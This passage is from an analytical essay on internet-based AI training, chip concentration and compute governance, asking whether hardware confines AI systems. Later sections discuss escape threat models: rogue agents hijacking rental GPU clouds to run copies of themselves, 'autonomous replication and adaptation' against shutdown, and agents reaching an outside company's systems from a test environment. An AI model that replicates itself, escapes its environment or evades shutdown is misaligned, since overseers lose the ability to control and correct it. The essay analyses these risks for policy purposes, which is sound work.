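Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, also lets sites work without waiting for one another. A central program combines the changes once enough sites have reported, and slower sites catch up later. This is useful even to a company with its own data centres. If every chip fails once a year, a system of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In the team's simulation of such a system, splitting the chips from a single group into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent.

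With fast private links, distance is a much smaller problem. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, using about 3,000 GPUs, and kept over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site.

### The largest models trained over the internet

The largest model known to have been fully trained over the internet is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing to a typical round. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs, which ruled out home computers.

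Every site trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent its changes. Out of every 4,096 numbers it sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position:

14 × 64 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

Sending the changes in full would take 32 bits per weight, 146 times as much as sending them compressed. Compression reduces each upload from 288 GB to about 2 GB.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, leaving the GPUs busy for 94.5 per cent of the time. They give each site's limits as 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at those speeds a site would need almost two and a half minutes to upload its 2 GB of changes and another ten to download the changes from 19 other sites. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU separately. If they applied to each site, the GPUs would have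 been busy for only about 60 per cent of the time, which is still far better than ordinary training could manage over such links.

The finished model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose the most likely continuation of a text, it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for Llama 2.

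Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 2026 run that trained a larger model, with 100 billion weights. The run split the model's layers across a chain of 16 machines, each with one A100 GPU, and three such chains worked in parallel across five American data centres. Compressing the data that passed between layers by a factor of 64 let the GPUs train about 65 per cent as fast as they would have side by side. The developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because they only wanted to show that the system worked. At the run's speed of 9,000 tokens a second, training on 1.1 trillion tokens, as Covenant-72B did, would have taken almost four years.

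The six-operation rule puts these runs on one scale. The comparison includes Marin 535B-A23B, an open research model that began at Stanford. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the model finished its main training in November.

| Model | Links between machines | Active weights | Tokens | Training operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orion-100B (stopped early) | internet | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
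| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B-A23B | linked racks | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Example from the training section | superpod | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Marin used about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B. It ran on 11 Nvidia racks with 72 GPUs each, for a planned three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Covenant-72B had about 135 GPUs of the same generation at a time, a sixth as many, and at 21 minutes a round its training would have lasted about 80 days. The number of GPUs can therefore account for nearly all of the difference in computing, which leaves little of it to attribute to the slow links.

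At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than Grok 4, a commercial model that was then one of the largest. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those internet-trained models. The computing used to train frontier models had been growing about fivefold a year, so the gap at the end of 2026 is probably several thousandfold.

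In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that a new team on the network behind Covenant-72B intended to start training a trillion-weight model in May. Teutonic-I, a model from the same network, has 10 billion weights.

Epoch AI expects such projects to be limited more by the supply of chips than by the links between them. Internet training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years if that continued, but people would have to contribute the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second while simulating proteins. A hundred days at that speed would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the example run in the table but less than a tenth of the month-long run that Nvidia uses to compare its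 chips.

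## Does dependence on special hardware confine an AI system?

Google revealed its TPUs in May 2016. Within days, Jim Babcock argued in *What Google’s TPUs Mean for AI Timing and Safety* that special chips could limit the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of task. If it runs on such chips, neither its developers nor the AI acting on its own can make it more powerful as quickly by renting more computers, because few of these chips are for rent. Babcock also argued that data centres full of AI chips make monitoring easier, because they concentrate AI development in predictable places.

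Babcock called TPUs "a very positive development from a safety standpoint", mainly because of their timing. In Babcock's view, the switch to specialised chips was bound to happen and would bring a sudden jump in computing power. A jump in 2016 was safer than one on the eve of AGI, which might carry AI straight past the stage at which researchers could best study it. This argument does not depend on the chips staying scarce.

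Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long disagreed with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single laboratory could pull far ahead of everyone else. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero's method was simple, so if nobody else could build it, the reason was that Google's TPUs were not generally available, that DeepMind had unusual expertise, or both.

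Later Go programs are strong evidence that TPUs weren't necessary. Facebook trained its replica on 2,000 GPUs, and Wu trained KataGo on at most 28. Other groups needed a lot of computing power at first, then much less as the methods improved.

Babcock claimed only that special hardware slows an AI system's growth and makes it easier to watch. A stronger claim is that such hardware confines the system to the data centres where it runs. That needs five premises:

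1. Strong performance needs accelerators.
2. Accelerators are few and in known places.
3. Consumer machines, alone or pooled, cannot stand in for them.
4. A slower or weaker copy would not matter.
5. A system must move in order to act elsewhere.

### Which abilities need accelerators

Training a frontier model requires data-centre accelerators, but playing Go at a superhuman level does not. A gaming PC can run a frontier model, though very slowly.

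"Strong" is a relative term, though, and the standard keeps rising. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing for training, f_h converts dollars into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is that performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. As both improve, reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it, and a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the biggest spenders.

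Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together these trends cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or about 160 over four years. The price of training one standard image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of more than 200.

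The leaders' spending has grown about as fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown by a factor of four a year and OpenAI's by a factor of three. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Suppose that an ability costs $100 million to train today and the cost keeps falling 3.6-fold a year. After four years it costs about $600,000, and after seven about $13,000. A small developer would reach that ability within the decade while remaining far behind the frontier. The best systems at any given date need accelerators, but a particular ability may not always need them. For confinement, the particular ability usually matters more, because a system that can do something harmful can still do it after a better system appears, unless the two compete directly.

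### How many accelerators there are, and who has them

A few companies own most of the world's AI accelerators, and their share is growing. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google has the most, with around 25 per cent of the capacity sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

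Manufacturing is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate supply chain and made about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

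But even a small share of the world's chips can be a large number. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is 160 times the number used to play AlphaZero's training games.

TPUs are also in more places than in 2016, when Google kept them in its own data centres. By November 2026, according to Vahdat, Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities. Google had begun letting customers install TPUs in their own buildings.

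Regulators have no record of where some chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. An H100 has a peak of about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that peak, 20,000 H100s could complete the example training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in about nine days. Those 20,000 chips are 3 per cent of the median estimate, but they would have to be together in one well-linked cluster, and smuggled chips may be scattered. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that even if governments can track most chips, the rest may be enough for a large training run.

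Accelerators can also be rented. In February 2018, less than two years after Babcock's essay, Google began renting out TPU boards for $6.50 an hour (Feldman, 2018, *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud*). Each board had four second-generation chips, apparently the same kind that AlphaGo had used to beat Ke Jie nine months earlier. Supplies were limited, and customers might have to queue.

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Ironwood, the seventh generation, as generally available and a newer chip, the TPU 8i Max, as "coming soon". Google Cloud's *SKU Groups* shows on-demand billing for seventh-generation TPUs in Columbus, London and Phoenix. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 GPU and, from the listings of 34 providers, a median advertised price of $3.53. Eight H100s can hold a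 trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, so at these prices running one copy costs about $22 to $28 an hour.

Chips listed for rent are not always available. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in September in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a review of companies that rent out GPUs, that "GPU supply has gone to zero". Very large orders take longer. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported in April that Anthropic had agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027.

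Babcock was right that nobody can add a great deal of computing power quickly, but the reason has changed. Babcock expected special chips to be harder to rent than ordinary GPUs, whereas in 2026 both are hard to get because demand for all AI chips exceeds supply.

The limit also affects developers less than Babcock's argument implies, because they already have the cluster that trained the model. Three TPU 8t chips can hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits, so a superpod of 9,600 could switch from training one model to running 3,200 copies of it, without the developer renting any more chips. Scarcity is a much greater obstacle to an outsider, or to an AI acting alone, than to the developer.

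The need for special hardware may also become more of an obstacle for developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their computing power faster than the world total has grown, partly by taking up capacity that other companies would have used. Epoch AI expects that once the top laboratories use most of the supply, their computing power will be able to grow only about as fast as chip production does.

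### Consumer machines and small clusters

Volunteers' home computers trained a strong Go program, so consumer machines can replace accelerators for that task. They are poor substitutes for accelerators when running a large language model. In the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, an agent running on the pool of 16 home desktops described earlier would write about 360,000 tokens, compared with 13 million on data-centre hardware. Adding more pools allows more agents to run but does not make any of them faster.

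Running a large model on consumer machines is also expensive. The five DGX Sparks needed to hold the model cost about $20,000, enough to rent eight H100s for more than 900 hours. Someone who wants to run a large model outside the big companies' data centres would probably do better with a few data-centre chips.

The same is true of training. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training spread over several clusters from training that relies on community contributors, and complain that policymakers often confuse the two. The largest model trained over the internet so far had community contributors, but each needed eight data-centre GPUs.

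A regulator who watches only large sites could miss training spread across small clusters, which weakens the premise that accelerators are in known places. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could split a job to stay below legal limits, and that such training would be harder to detect and shut down. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent developer might evade the traffic checks.

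Frontier training runs, though, probably use several thousand times as much computing as training runs over the internet, so scattered small clusters cannot yet replace a large data centre.

### What a slow copy can do

A copy on a home machine may be hundreds of times slower than the original, and there will usually be fewer such copies. How much this matters depends on the task and the opponent.

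In Go, a slow copy would lose to the same program on four TPUs, but it would still beat every human. Many other tasks have a level beyond which extra ability hardly matters, and on those tasks weaker systems catch up. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s.

Speed matters most when there is a deadline or an opponent who reacts. A trillion-weight model on a gaming PC could not hold a conversation or respond in time to someone trying to stop it, but it could work through a long plan with no deadline.

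The number of copies matters most when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a model succeeds half the time, three independent attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and one slow machine can make them one after another. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it needs about 6,900 attempts for a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. A long agent job takes the gaming PC almost four days, so it would need more than 70 years to make that many attempts, while parallel agents in a data centre could make them all at once.

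The best argument for the premise is that even a small lead can be worth a great deal in a zero-sum contest such as trading, as Pilz and colleagues point out. A company with a stronger model could also use it for protection, for example by finding and fixing software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. A copy of last year's best system would then face defences built with a stronger model.

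This works only if the defenders act in time and apply the fixes everywhere. Pilz and colleagues add that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so heavily that even a better model cannot undo the harm. A weak copy is therefore fairly harmless when it has to compete with stronger systems, but may be dangerous where a single success is enough to cause serious harm.

### Acting without moving

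AlphaGo was running on servers in the United States when it beat Lee Sedol in Seoul, where a person placed its stones. A language-model agent works in a similar way, except that software carries out its instructions.

An AI system can act on distant computers while sending very little data. A token is about four characters of text, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second sends about 200 bytes a second. Sending the weights of a trillion-weight model over a 60-megabit home line would take 19 hours, but the same line could carry the output of more than 30,000 such agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents reached an outside company's systems from a test environment in July 2026.

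A system that depends on a data centre can therefore act elsewhere without moving, even though its calculations must happen in the data centre. No improvement in hardware or methods was needed for this.

Dependence on special hardware still helps with safety. As long as the weights stay in one company's data centre, the company can record what the system does, cut its connections or switch it off, whereas a copy elsewhere could keep running after the original had stopped. But the company has to notice a problem in time, and switching off the system does not undo what it has already done.

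An AI system could also move by taking over other hardware remotely. Nanos and colleagues quote a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Sutskever thinks their security is weak, and that the next agents to go rogue will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. An AI system that did this would not need consumer machines, money or GPUs available to rent.

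A shortage of GPUs offers some protection. If every GPU is rented, an intruder has to take chips from a paying customer, who will probably notice. There are also few enough rental companies that governments and AI developers could help them improve their security, as Sutskever recommends.

### Oversight through concentrated hardware

Babcock's point about monitoring has grown into a field of policy called compute governance, in which governments control AI through the hardware it needs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the basic case for it: "There is no frontier AI without frontier compute." But the paper is sceptical of using this approach within the United States, because so far it has mainly been used to deny chips to America's adversaries, and a domestic system has to do more than deny access.

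Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes the most demanding version. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all but small clusters into monitored data centres, track every new chip, and let other states verify that they have done so. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper or easier to spread out. Existing models could keep running.

The plan focuses on training because training is much easier to control. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every cluster large enough to run it. Training also leaves many copies of the model on many chips, and no known method can prove to a rival state that all of them have been deleted.

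Barnett also sets out how governments could lose this kind of control, and how hard each loss would be to reverse:

| Development | Consequence | Reversible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips spread too widely to track | Large training runs can escape notice | With difficulty |
| Training works across many small clusters | Each cluster can stay below the limit | With difficulty |
| Better methods need less computing | Dangerous training falls below the limit | Almost impossible |
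| Operators defeat the monitoring on chips | Inspectors need more intrusive checks | Yes |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | States must monitor running as well as training | Almost impossible |
| Its weights become public | Anyone with a small cluster can run it | Almost impossible |

Several of these are already under way. One of Barnett's remedies is to sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and offer them remote access instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. But Google has decided to install TPUs in customers' own buildings, which spreads the hardware across more sites.

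*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) casts more doubt on limits based on training, listing three ways round them. A developer can make a model more capable without extra training by letting it reason for longer. Distillation can produce a comparable model with much less computing. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in its main training.

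Restricting chips would not necessarily stop AI methods from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on computing would dramatically slow the discovery of better methods, and concludes that governments would probably have to combine caps with other measures, such as laws.

Both sides largely accept the same facts but disagree about how long they will remain true. Pilz and colleagues expect new dangerous abilities to appear first in models from the companies that spend the most, so overseeing those few companies would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain relevant even if training becomes more dispersed. The evidence on chips supports this view within limits. Concentrated hardware gives governments real control over who trains the next frontier model,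 but much less over who runs an existing one.

A chip's owner may also know little about how it is used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a regulator who asks the owner of a data centre may still have to find out who is renting it and what they are running. Epoch AI notes that US export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, subject to some restrictions, so the user of a chip in a known building may be on another continent.

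### From AlphaGo to later systems

Hardware did not confine AlphaGo. The program stayed where it was because DeepMind did not release the weights and because AlphaGo could only choose moves.

Hardware limits who can train today's frontier models much more than who can run them. Training one takes thousands of linked accelerators, but anyone who has the weights can run a copy on a rented server. For closed models, keeping the weights secret is therefore a more important barrier than the shortage of chips. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so only the cost and availability of hardware limit who can run it.

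Later systems could differ in two ways. First, they might be able to keep themselves running. Barnett uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire computing power, copy one's own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts at a shutdown. Many such systems might be harmless, but a dangerous one would be extremely hard to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and notes that even these might fail. A system that needed a rack of accelerators could hide on far fewer machines than one that could run on a laptop.

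AI systems might also do AI research, which would speed up the fall in costs. Barnett cites estimates that better methods already cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He says that compute governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model.

The time needed to reach that point can only be estimated roughly. An RTX 5090 running at 40 per cent of its rated 8-bit speed does about 10²² operations in a year, and the example training run needs about 1,100 times as many. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after about six and a half years a single card could train an equally capable model in one year. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, the wait would be less than two years. Faster cards would shorten the wait, but limited memory could lengthen it. The example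 model needs 16 terabytes during training and the card has 32 gigabytes, so the better methods would also have to produce a much smaller model.
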